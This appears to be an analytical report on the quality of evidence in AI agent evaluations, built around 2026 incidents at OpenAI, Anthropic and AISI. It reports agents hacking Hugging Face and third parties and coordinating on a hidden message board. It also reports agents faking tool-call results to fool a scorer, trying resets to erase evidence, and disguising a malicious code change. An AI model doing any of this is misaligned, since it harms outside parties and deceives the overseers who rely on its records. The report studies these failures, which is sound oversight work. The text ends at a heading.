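# Evidence quality and stated limits in evaluations of AI system behaviour

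## Claims about AI behaviour and the records behind them

Evaluators of AI systems try to establish what a system can do, or what it did. Developers evaluate their models before release, and government institutes and independent organisations run their own tests. In the summer of 2026, evaluators from all three groups also investigated incidents in which systems under test had acted against real people and organisations. Most of the systems concerned are AI agents, which are language models with access to tools. An agent reads its instructions, writes some text, issues a command to a computer, reads the result and repeats the process, sometimes for thousands of steps. Someone who reports that an agent broke into a server, or that it never tried to deceive anyone, has rarely watched the run as it happened, so the claim rests on stored records of those steps and on somebody's reading of them.

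In this report, a run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. The transcript is the stored text of that run: the instructions, the agent's messages and reasoning, its tool calls and their results. A log is any machine-made record of activity, including records outside the transcript, such as a list of network connections. The chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. The evaluator is whoever makes the claim, whether the developer, a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or an outside organisation.

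### What a pass rate leaves out

Published results about an agent usually give its pass rate, the share of tasks it completed in a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with an automatic scorer). In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that this number cannot support the conclusions people draw from it, because each run is counted only as a pass or a fail and very different runs can get the same result. An agent that passes a bug-fixing task may have understood the bug, or it may have copied the fix from the project's version history. Of two coding agents that fail, one may have made a syntax error and the other may have deleted a whole branch of the codebase. Their hardest case is a model that reasons about deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly. Its answer is identical to that of a model that never considered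 deception, so no improvement to the scorer could distinguish them.

Their remedy is to study the whole run, which they divide into inputs (instructions, tools, system prompt), execution (the loop of reasoning, tool calls and results) and outputs (the final submission and its grading). They call the record of a run a log, which is roughly what other evaluators call a transcript. How much of the log an evaluator needs depends on the question. The execution alone may be enough to spot a skilful move. To decide whether an agent cheated, the evaluator also needs the full instructions, because whether something is cheating depends on the rules the agent was given.

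Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which the agent plays a customer-service worker who talks to a simulated customer, changes bookings in a database and has to follow a policy document. The score was the estimated probability that five independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. Using AI reviewers (language models that read and classify transcripts) and a manual check of each task, they found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In some, the answer key contradicted the policy; in others, the instructions were ambiguous or the database was wrong. Without those tasks, the average score of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Agents almost never passed a faulty task five times out of five, so removing half the tasks nearly doubled the average. A separate team had flagged 24 of the 50 tasks, 20 of them the same ones, so the faults are unlikely to be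 the product of one group's reading.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass rates, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to break the policy when the simulated customer pressed for an exception. This comparison used 13 tasks and an AI reviewer's labels, so the factor of four is rough.

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections to reading transcripts. The first is that a properly built benchmark would make it unnecessary. They reply that designers cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find. The second is that a success counts however the agent achieved it. They reply that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will act in practice, and that a success may not recur if the setting changes slightly. (This objection has no force where the question is whether an agent attacked somebody's server, since the task score is then irrelevant.) The third and most serious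 is that long transcripts require AI reviewers, which raises the original problem again for the reviewers. They partly concede this. They think that looking for one specified behaviour is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, but they claim only that the method is necessary, not that it is sufficient. Some of them also work at organisations that make tools for reading transcripts, so they have a stake in the answer, though this does not affect the case of the identical honest answers.

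Much of their argument is about validity. A score has internal validity if it tracks the ability the benchmark's designers wanted to measure, and external validity if that ability carries over to real use. Evidence quality, by contrast, is how well the records support a statement about what the agent did in these particular runs. Someone with complete and genuine transcripts of a broken τ-Bench task knows exactly what the agent did, although the score is worthless as a measure of skill. If the benchmark is flawless but half the transcripts are missing, the score can be a good measure of skill even though no one can check everything the agent did.

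### Three investigations from 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must break into software through a specified vulnerability. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a shared message board, and hundreds of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models and datasets. Three outsiders investigated the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two were staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third was a Redwood Research researcher under contract to METR. They worked on OpenAI's premises with a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw chain of thought. They could ask for more data, and got it several times, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.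 OpenAI set the date range and agreed with METR on seven questions, which did not cover how well safeguards worked or the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. METR received no compensation except free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own cyber evaluations for runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet from environments that should have been closed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the first round of that search, which Anthropic carried out with Irregular, the company whose test environments were involved. Anthropic was both the developer and the evaluator, and it chose which transcripts to search. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), which followed in September, reports a far wider search, a fourth incident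 and a closer study of the first three. By then METR had signed an agreement to investigate all four independently.

The remaining case comes from AISI, which tests the most capable models for the British government. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in one of its cyber evaluations took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, according to its *Incident Report*. Staff then reviewed all the runs, using automated scans of the transcripts and expert reading. AISI designed and ran the test and investigated the incident, though the models came from Anthropic and OpenAI. It too intends to have METR review the incident.

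### Five kinds of claim

Evaluators in these cases made statements of five kinds, and evidence that is ample for one kind can be close to useless for another.

The simplest claim is that something happened. AISI reported that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. One genuine record is enough to support a claim like this, even if many of the other transcripts are missing. In this case, a human maintainer of the project, who was outside the test, had also seen the change and rejected it.

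Saying how often something happened requires counting all the runs and applying the same definition to each. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, across seven models. Its breakdown implies that 9 of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%) and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), while the other 44 runs had none. The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. A standard 95% interval for the overall rate is about 4.5% to 14.4%, but it assumes independence, so the real uncertainty is probably wider. The true rate would also be higher if AISI missed cases and lower if it counted false alarms. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a few confirmed instances may be enough to show that a rare and serious act occurs, and that the evaluator should then concentrate on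 not missing any, whereas both missed cases and false alarms distort an estimate of how a behaviour affects results.

Claims that something did not happen are much harder to support. In an August 2026 security update, METR (2026) wrote that after an initial scan it "currently" had no evidence of agents hacking third parties in its own evaluations. This careful wording describes only the state of a search. To say outright that no agent had hacked anyone, METR would need records of all the relevant activity, a search that covered all of them, and reason to think the search would have flagged a real case. Anthropic was blunter in September, when it wrote that Claude "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions" in its four incidents. That flat denial is easier to defend because the incidents comprised only seven runs, although Anthropic had not yet studied one of them as closely as the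 rest.

An evaluator can have a record of every command an agent issued and still not know why the agent issued them. In July Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation, a belief that appeared repeatedly in its chain of thought. In September Anthropic withdrew its confidence in that explanation because it had relied solely on what Claude said it believed. In the meantime, its researchers had gathered a different kind of evidence by restarting the model from points partway through a transcript, changing what it could see about its surroundings, and checking whether its actions changed too. Claims about causes need this kind of intervention or another method that serves a similar purpose.

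Records cover only runs that have taken place, so they do not show what a system would do elsewhere. AISI acknowledged that it could not yet say how likely such behaviour was in other contexts. A planned test with many runs has the same limit. In November Anthropic published Siren, an evaluation that placed six Claude models in deliberately weakened test environments and counted how often they misused resources beyond the permitted area. Mythos 5 did so in 25.8% of scenarios, but Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) notes that the rates do not estimate how common the behaviour is in everyday use. One reason, reported in Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, is that the four newest models raised the possibility of a test in 43 to 67% of scenarios, and the researchers do not know whether suspicion or training explains their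 restraint. To predict behaviour in another setting, an evaluator has to argue that the settings are alike in the respects that matter, because a larger sample from the first setting would not show that they are.

### From the act to the published claim

An agent's act goes through five stages before it is described in a report. A machine records the act, someone keeps the record and selects it for study, a person or an AI reviewer reads it, the evaluator draws a conclusion, and the parties clear the report for publication. To see how this process can go wrong, suppose that an agent, two thousand steps into a cybersecurity task, finds a file of passwords and issues a one-line command that uploads it to a stranger's server.

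The software that runs the test normally records the upload command in the transcript. But if the agent earlier started a background program that performs the upload, the transcript contains only the launch of that program. The agent may also have tampered with its tools so that the transcript shows a harmless command in place of the real one. METR found small-scale tests of this trick in the Hugging Face case. A network log might still contain the connection, and monitoring of network traffic first alerted AISI.

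A correctly written line can still disappear later, as stretches of activity did in the OpenAI runs when the agents' working environments reset. It can also survive in a transcript that nobody selects. OpenAI assembled most of METR's transcripts by searching for a piece of text that identified the main message board, so a run that never touched the board would have been left out of the collection that the evaluators then searched. Anthropic's first search missed a group of transcripts because the company had not realised that those runs had internet access.

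A reviewer also has to notice the relevant line in the record. Many transcripts in the Hugging Face case contained millions of tokens (words or fragments of words), and METR delegated most of the reading to AI reviewers. If the agent had described its upload as a routine backup, a reviewer might well have repeated that description. Something similar did happen when an agent attached an innocuous note to a malicious code change, and the AI reviewer's summary did not make the deception clear.

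A human who does see the command must still judge whether the upload was a breach or a legitimate move. That depends on which servers the instructions allowed, and an evaluator who lacks the instructions may classify it as normal activity. Finally, developers who open their records to outsiders commonly keep the right to redact, or remove, information before publication. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers a different subject, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In the invented case, a developer might redact the server's name, and readers could then no longer tell that the server belonged to a stranger.

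Small losses at each step add up. Suppose the command has a 95% chance of being recorded correctly, a 90% chance of being in the set of records searched, an 80% chance of being noticed by a reviewer, a 90% chance of being interpreted correctly and a 95% chance of being cleared for publication, with each figure conditional on success at the previous step. The chance that it reaches the public is the product of the five, about 58%. These figures are invented, and an agent that concealed its actions would lower several of them at once. The effect of losing the command also depends on the type of claim. An evaluator who would have reported the upload reports nothing, but one who reports that no upload happened makes a false claim.

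## Missing records and how to measure what is missing

Coverage is the share of the relevant activity that an evaluator's records contain. The figure means little unless the evaluator states which activity counts and in what unit it is measured. Suppose an evaluator has transcripts for 95 of 100 runs, all with the same number of actions, and each transcript is missing the last tenth of its run. Coverage is then 95% by runs and about 86% by actions. The records still can't support a claim about how the agents finished their tasks, because every transcript is missing the end of the run.

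To find out what one record lacks, an evaluator needs a second record of the same events, made by different software. In the Hugging Face case, METR had one in the agents' message board. The board was in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran so that agents could install programs without open internet access. Agents could create directories there, and they wrote their messages as directory names. Artifactory therefore held one copy of each message, and the transcript of the agent that posted it should have held another.

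### How records go missing

Transcripts omit some activity, such as what a program does after an agent leaves it running in the background. METR traced one board message to a script that posted a notice whenever the archiving tool tar ran. The message appeared about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended. Ordinary logging can also fail unnoticed. OpenAI (2026) described such a failure, unrelated to the agents, in the audit log of its API platform. During a move to a new service, an incorrect setting caused the system to drop log events. A second fault disrupted the monitoring, no alert existed for a fall in log volume, and OpenAI learned of the gap from a customer.

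Resets removed activity that the software had already recorded. Each agent worked in a container, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer. When a container reset, the recent part of the transcript disappeared, along with the agent's own memory of it, but messages on the board survived. One agent reasoned about messages that it had evidently written but did not remember sending. Using a method that did not rely on the board, METR estimated that resets removed 3–4% of the agents' activity after they had found the board. (The raw calculation gave 7.5%, which METR considers too high for reasons that OpenAI redacted.) The resets came in waves, including two large ones late on 10 July and early on 11 July, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face accelerated, so the loss in those hours may well exceed the average.

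Other transcripts are cut off early, but METR could not say how many, partly because a transcript that ends where the agent stopped looks the same as one that ends where the recording failed. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large group of agents stopped at once, including all eleven that an AI reviewer had classified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR thinks an external process killed them but did not examine the ends of their transcripts to confirm this. Its searches also found fewer final submissions than it expected, which it attributes partly to the sudden exits and partly to missing endings. METR therefore knows much less about how agents cheated when submitting answers than about how they prepared to cheat.

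Activity can also be missing from the record because it happened somewhere that nobody copied. METR's copy of the board came from one directory tree in Artifactory, but agents also left messages in at least one other tree, in the descriptive fields attached to stored files, and in requests for web pages with invented names, which Artifactory then saved. The earliest board METR knows of from these runs used the invented page names and was about five hours older than the main one. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages inside Artifactory, which METR found plausible but did not check carefully. Agents also exchanged files through an outside service and through Hugging Face datasets. METR has no percentage for that traffic, only an impression from its scans that it was a small minority.

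Selecting which transcripts to study leaves out whole runs. OpenAI assembled the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web addresses and the vulnerabilities the agents had used. It chose a later group of 1,196 by a simpler rule, taking every ExploitGym transcript from two models between 7 and 13 July that contained the main board's name. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and some could conceivably have attacked Hugging Face without visiting the board. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes an agent in a May training run that found an exposed Hugging Face access token and used it to look for a file.

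Finally, a surviving record can lack the details that make it useful. METR's transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them from moments when an agent learned the time, for instance by running a command that prints the date, and spaced the actions between those moments evenly. To test the method, it hid known times one by one and predicted them from their neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered actions close to other known times, which are easier to estimate, and the worst error was about nine hours. Errors of that size can reverse the order of events. METR found three agents that seem to have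 faked a command's output before the agent whose method became popular, and it lists inaccurate timestamps as one possible explanation.

### The message-tracing test

To measure coverage, METR drew 100 messages at random from those posted on the main board between 7 and 13 July, leaving out fragments of files. An AI agent then searched the roughly 1,300 transcripts for the command that had posted each message, with instructions to try other methods if the first search failed. It found the command for 93 messages. For six more it identified the author but not the command, and for one it found neither. (The rows of METR's table add up to 101, perhaps because one message sent by a background script fits two of them.)

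The dataset included the author's transcript for 99 of the 100 messages, and the transcript showed the author posting the message for 93. METR concludes that the agents in its dataset produced "well over 95%" of the relevant board activity, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it.

With a sample of 100, both estimates are uncertain. The exact 95% interval excludes any true value that would produce a result at least this extreme, in one direction, less than 2.5% of the time. For 99 of 100, the interval runs from about 94.6% to just under 100%, and for 93 of 100, from about 86% to 97%. "Well over 95%" fairly describes the best estimate, but the sample does not establish that the true figure is that high. If the true figure were exactly 95%, a sample of 100 would still have no more than one miss about 4% of the time. A sample of 1,000 with ten misses would have given the same estimate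 of 99%, with a lower limit of about 98%.

The test also gives weaker evidence about the attack on Hugging Face than about the board as a whole. In two earlier samples, described below, about 15% of the messages concerned the attack. If the share was the same here, only about 15 of the 100 messages did. Even if METR traced all of them to an author, the lower limit for attack messages alone would be about 78%.

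Sampling by message also favours agents that post often. If 60 of 1,200 agents were missing from the dataset and each had posted one message, they would make up 5% of the agents but only about 0.1% of the board's roughly 63,000 messages. A sample of 100 messages would probably include none of theirs. Agents usually signed with a consistent name, so an evaluator who wanted to cover more agents could randomly sample names instead of messages.

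The overlap between the test and the selection rule is more troublesome. OpenAI chose most of the transcripts because they mentioned the main board, and METR tested the collection with messages from that same board. The high score is good evidence that the search for the board's name worked, but it provides no evidence about agents that used another channel or worked alone, since neither the sample nor the selection rule could have picked them up.

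### What the larger dataset changed

METR had already tried the test on the first 285 transcripts. Of 100 random messages, 15 concerned the attack, and METR could identify the writer for only three of them. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts in more detail and identified the writer for six, so at least three of the six came from better searching. The sampling error with 15 messages is also very large, with exact intervals of about 4% to 48% for three of 15 and 16% to 68% for six of 15.

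OpenAI then repeated the exercise with 2,000 random messages and narrowed them to around 300 that were very clearly about attacking Hugging Face. It traced 25% of these to an author in the set, and put the real figure at roughly 30% because its search missed some true matches. Sampling error for about 300 messages is around five percentage points in either direction, so the larger sample was enough to show that most of the attack's messages came from authors outside the set, even though OpenAI had built the set by looking for signs of the attack.

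METR had warned in its draft that it could be missing important events. After its replication, OpenAI offered a more complete collection, and several of METR's conclusions changed when it arrived in mid-August.

With the smaller set, METR was still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. It was also unsure whether a name on the board always referred to the same agent. The larger set usually contained both the author of a message and the agents that had read it, so METR could see what each message meant in context, sort messages by project, and reconstruct how the large joint projects developed. Once it could trace almost any message to its author, METR became more confident that names were usually consistent, and it began to refer to agents by name. It had previously misread "PHASEONE", which agents often wrote, as a stage of a joint project. PHASEONE was the name of an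 agent, usually one that had sent hundreds of assignments to others.

METR also learned at this stage that agents had faked some of the command results in their transcripts, but having more data may not fully explain the discovery. METR came across the first examples while following up an earlier search for deception that had not flagged them, and then designed a new search, which found at least 96 affected transcripts out of about 1,300. At the same rate, the original 285 would have included about 20, so METR may have had examples from the start.

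The final report still mixes results from the two collections. METR ran its classifiers on 10 to 30 transcripts from the smaller set to see whether agents understood that they were doing something unintended. Its examples of agents evading automated security checks also come from an earlier search of that set. METR says so in its notes. Thirty transcripts are enough to show that some agents knew they were doing something unintended, but they are a weak basis for saying how rarely an ethical objection stopped an agent.

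### Bounds on the true rate

An evaluator who knows her coverage can work out how far the missing runs could move her result. Let c be the coverage, counted in runs, and let p be the share of recorded runs that show some behaviour. Let q be the share of missing runs that show it. The true share is then

cp + (1 − c)q.

Nobody knows q, but it must be between 0 and 1. The true share is therefore at least cp, if q is 0, and at most cp + (1 − c), if q is 1.

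| Coverage | True share if 20% of recorded runs show the behaviour | True share if none do |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6% to 76% | 0% to 70% |
| 60% | 12% to 52% | 0% to 40% |
| 90% | 18% to 28% | 0% to 10% |
| 99% | 19.8% to 20.8% | 0% to 1% |

The bounds are 1 − c apart, whatever the evaluator observed. Reading the same transcripts more carefully can correct p but cannot narrow the gap. At 30% coverage, an observed rate of 20% is compatible with both a fairly rare behaviour and one that most agents share.

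METR found faked command results in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the dataset. If the dataset held 95% of the relevant agents, the true share would lie between about 7% and 12%. If it held only 30%, the same rate would give a range of about 2% to 72%. Both calculations assume that METR's search found every case in the transcripts it had, which METR doubts.

Coverage is an estimate, so a cautious evaluator will use the lower end of its interval in the formula. The unit of coverage also has to match the unit of the claim. The 99 of 100 in the tracing test is a count of messages, so a claim about the share of agents needs coverage measured by agent.

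Gaps inside transcripts make the strict bounds much wider. Once a reviewer sees the behaviour in a run, later gaps in that transcript make no difference, but if she doesn't see it, any gap might hide it. Suppose that 99% of runs have transcripts, the behaviour is seen in 20% of those, and half of the apparently clean transcripts have a gap. If every one of those gaps hid the behaviour, the true share could be as high as about 60%. Most of METR's transcripts have small gaps, so a bound this strict would rule out very little there.

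To get a narrower range, the evaluator must assume something about where the gaps fall. If a gap removes a random 7% of a run, any single act has a 7% chance of being lost. If an agent does the same thing at three widely separated moments, gaps of that kind will almost certainly leave some trace of it. Small random gaps are therefore a minor problem for claims about persistent behaviour, such as agents looking for ways to tamper with their transcripts, but they matter more for a claim about one command that an agent issued once.

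### When the behaviour causes the loss

If records disappear for reasons unrelated to what the agents did, the surviving records are a random sample. Suppose 300 of 1,000 runs survive at random, and 60 of those show the behaviour. The observed rate is 20%, and a standard interval for the true rate is about 16% to 25%. The worst-case bounds for the same data are 6% and 76%, so the narrower range depends entirely on the assumption that the loss was random.

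The assumption that records are lost at random fails if the behaviour destroys its own record. Suppose that 200 of another 1,000 runs show the behaviour, and that it wipes the record in half of those 200. The evaluator has 900 runs left, of which 100 show the behaviour, so she observes a rate of 11%. A calculation that treats the loss as random gives an interval of about 9% to 13%, which excludes the true rate of 20%. More runs would narrow the interval around the wrong rate. The worst-case bounds of 10% and 20% include the true rate, but only as the upper bound.

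METR had reason to worry about missing records because some of the Hugging Face agents tested ways to fake the results of commands, and a bad test could crash the environment the agent was running in. One agent's transcript ends about 22 seconds after the agent faked a result. Another agent warned the others to stop an experiment because the volunteers had gone silent. METR found that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning, while no other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four. METR did not have the chance to confirm that the experiment caused the agents to stop.

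METR still had transcripts of these agents up to the point where they stopped. An evaluator who discards crashed runs as technical failures would have lost these transcripts, and with them some of the agents most willing to take risks.

Agents also tried to trigger resets. One considered doing so to remove evidence from its transcript that it had seen a forbidden answer. METR found no case in which this worked, but it might have missed one because a reset would have erased the recent activity. METR's confidence that no agent had succeeded by 13 July comes largely from the board, where messages survived resets and showed that agents had put considerable effort into triggering and predicting them, with a long history of failure. Even so, METR saw weak circumstantial evidence that agents' experiments with faked command results caused some resets. If that is right, the losses were not entirely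 random, and the 3–4% average is a poor estimate of the losses for the agents that ran those experiments.

An evaluator who has a second record can test for this kind of loss. In METR's case, she could compare the messages whose commands were missing with those whose commands were present. If commands were missing twice as often for messages about tampering as for requests for help with a task, she would know that the surviving transcripts understate tampering. METR's sample contained only seven missing commands, too few for this comparison, but a sample of 2,000 messages would probably have contained more than a hundred.

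### What operators must log and keep

The logging rules in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 are fairly specific, but they concern high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Once the rules apply, companies that provide or use such systems will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months under Articles 19 and 26, unless other law sets a different period. The Act mostly describes what the logs should make possible, such as detecting risks, and lets the provider choose which events to record. It requires the start and end time of each use only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Even a log that met this requirement could lack the action-by-action times that METR had to reconstruct.

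The Act also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system goes on the market or into service. This would probably cover OpenAI's internal evaluation of a research model it did not intend to release. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* raises a similar doubt about whether Europe's reporting rules cover the model that did most of the work. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for managing AI systems, an organisation decides at which stages to keep event logs, with a minimum of while the system is in use. The standard sets no fixed period for keeping them.

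Developers have wide discretion over the records of their own tests, and outsiders may find it hard to learn which records still exist. After agents gained administrator access to Artifactory in June, OpenAI took the affected installation offline on 5 July and preserved its storage. According to METR, OpenAI attested that switching to a new installation the next day erased all the messages on the earlier board. Both statements can be true if the new installation started empty and OpenAI kept the old disks. METR saw no board activity from 26 June to 6 July and only one transcript from before the switch. For the rest of that period, it had OpenAI's assurance that it was missing no critical steps.

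## False entries and stated reasons in the record

An evaluator with a record of every run still has to check its integrity, meaning whether the entries are genuine and unaltered. Integrity is separate from coverage. A log can contain every command and still contain a false entry if an agent has altered a line, and a transcript that lost its last hour in a reset may contain only genuine lines. False entries are in one way worse than missing ones, because an evaluator who knows that a tenth of her runs are missing can work out how far they might move her result, but she counts a false entry as data without knowing it is false.

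### Tool calls that agents falsified

The Hugging Face agents had a practical reason to tamper with their transcripts. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent had to submit a flag, a piece of data that proves it has broken into its target. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to compute the flags without breaking in, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that did this. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags without tampering. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. In the cases METR saw, their stated reason was always to fool the scorer, not people.

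METR's search flagged 96 transcripts containing falsified tool calls, where the text shows one command but the computer ran another. In one case, a command should have printed a certain word but printed a different one, and the agent noted with excitement that the trick had worked. All the cases METR found were small tests like this one and easy to recognise. The count of 96 is a minimum, because METR knows of cases that its AI reviewers missed, including one by the agent that founded the main board.

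An agent had to prepare the falsification with actions that stayed visible in its transcript, and the transcript also contained every result the agent received. An evaluator who finds the preparation can therefore focus her doubts on the entries that follow it. Small tests in 7% of transcripts hardly affect conclusions about what hundreds of agents did together, because those conclusions are based on many transcripts and on the board. The tests matter more for a claim about one agent that depends on a few lines.

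### Whether larger falsifications would have shown

METR also looked for subtler falsification, and for agents that had faked many tool calls to achieve some further goal. It found neither but could not rule them out, because completely successful tampering might leave no trace in the transcript. METR thinks this is unlikely because the crude tests it saw were far less sophisticated than tampering that erases its own traces. If agents had attempted such tampering, METR would expect to have seen some attempts that only partly succeeded.

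For this to be good evidence, the intermediate cases must be fairly numerous and fairly easy to see. Suppose there were k of them, and METR had an independent chance d of noticing each one. The chance that it would notice none is then

(1 − d)^k.

If there were five cases and METR had a 50% chance of noticing each, it would miss all five 3% of the time. If the chance were 10%, it would miss all five 59% of the time. METR did not measure this chance. Its search missed some of the crude cases, and intermediate ones would presumably be harder to spot.

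The lack of intermediate cases is also stronger evidence against some kinds of tampering than against others. An agent that can fake one result can fake fifty without learning anything new, so agents could have started faking results heavily without an intermediate stage. METR's only evidence against this is its direct search. Erasing earlier entries was different because the agents had repeatedly failed to do it. They worked on the problem together and shared their tools, so an agent that solved it would have had good reason to tell the others. METR saw no such announcement but did not look thoroughly. A thorough search of the board would have tested the conclusion more directly than the lack of intermediate cases does.

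An agent had the most to gain from faking a result near the end of its run, when it needed to show how it had captured the flag. One agent asked whether the method could stage a legitimate-looking capture, and the agents that had developed it said it could but warned against trying it yet. Many agents then stopped on 12 July, probably before they had submitted anything. They may never have had the chance to use the method in earnest, which makes METR's conclusion more plausible. But METR's transcripts were weakest at the ends of runs, so METR could easily have missed an agent that faked its final result.

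### The developer's assurance

OpenAI attested that the transcripts it supplied were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction. The attestation is an interested party's statement about its own conduct, but it has some value because a false one would harm OpenAI if an employee or a later inquiry exposed it. It covers only what OpenAI's staff did to the text, not what the agents did to it, what the resets removed or which transcripts OpenAI selected.

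METR could only partly check the assurance. Its message-tracing test rules out large cuts to the board activity but would have missed a dozen deleted lines. An evaluator could rule out small deletions by copying the transcripts directly from the system that stores them, which METR could not do. Alternatively, a developer could give an outsider a cryptographic fingerprint of each transcript as soon as the run ends. Any later change to the text would produce a different fingerprint, but the fingerprint would not reveal an entry that the agent falsified when writing it.

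### Records outside the agent's reach

A second record corroborates a transcript only if the same fault is unlikely to have affected both. Suppose 5% of the relevant entries in a transcript and 5% of those in a network log are false. If the faults are independent, both records of an event will be false 0.25% of the time. If any agent that can alter one record can also alter the other, the figure may be close to 5%, in which case the second record adds almost no evidence.

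It can be hard to establish that an agent could not write to a record. Before OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had sometimes tried to edit or delete messages. METR saw no attempt succeed in its transcripts, but by 19 July agents had obtained administrator permissions on a cluster that ran Artifactory, and METR had no transcripts from that period. It thinks material alteration is unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to want it, but cannot rule it out. OpenAI also reports that an agent gained full control of the virtual machine surrounding its sandbox on 9 July. From then on, the agent could have altered a log kept on that machine.

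Records held by the attacked party are usually more reliable, since neither the developer nor the evaluator controls them. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, four days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own models. Hugging Face could not have fitted its account to OpenAI's records, so the intrusion is about as well supported as any fact in the case. The end date is also well supported, because Hugging Face reports that it cut off access on 13 July and METR could see from the agents' transcripts that they lost access then.

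Hugging Face's detailed reconstruction is not fully independent, because it relies on the agent's logs. In a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company says it recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July from logs on a code sandbox that the agent had used. If this was the rented sandbox that METR describes as a staging ground for the attack, the agents had full control inside it and could in principle have altered those logs. The reconstruction would then be a weaker check on the agents, though still a useful one on OpenAI.

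Agreement among published reports on the attack can mislead, because a detail that appears in several of them may still have only one source. METR took some technical details from Hugging Face and OpenAI, and OpenAI drew on METR's investigation for its own analysis. OpenAI also engaged CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings.

Network logs are valuable because they are often kept on machines separate from the ones an agent works on. The data transfer that alerted AISI went through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. A log can show that a connection took place and how much data passed through it, but with Tor it does not show the final destination. AISI learned about the malicious code change by reviewing the agent's activity. The public GitHub pages were not a reliable substitute, because the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless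 after someone challenged it. GitHub confirmed that some of the actions violated its terms of service.

An attacked organisation's failure to notice anything is much weaker evidence. After its first search, Anthropic reached two of the three organisations whose systems Claude had broken into, and neither had detected the activity.

### Reasoning as evidence of motive

Most of these records are evidence of what an agent did. To work out why, evaluators rely heavily on its chain of thought, which changed the conclusion in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test solutions. Fortune (2026) said in late July that the AI did not know it was hacking. METR read the agents' reasoning and disagreed with both claims. It found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks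 were impossible. It also found that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. An agent with any of these motives might have issued much the same commands, so server logs alone could not have shown why the agents acted.

There is some reason to trust the chain of thought in this case, because agents that wanted to falsify their commands showed no interest in manipulating it, and one wondered whether anyone logged its thoughts at all. A model has less reason to tailor its reasoning to a reader if it does not expect one. One leading coordinator's behaviour also fits METR's account. The coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its ExploitGym target, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. But its transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of budget.

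A genuine chain of thought can still leave out what determined the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of six environments they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases. The percentages for these older models may not hold for current ones, but Anthropic cites tests of Mythos 5 as evidence that models still do not always verbalise everything they are thinking.

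METR replied to this line of research in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It tested models with hints that were too complicated to exploit without writing out the reasoning, and found that the models almost always revealed what they were doing. The two results are compatible, because a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down but can hardly plan a break-in over thousands of steps that way. The chain of thought should therefore be fairly good evidence of an agent's plan and much poorer evidence of a bias in its judgement.

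### Anthropic's two explanations

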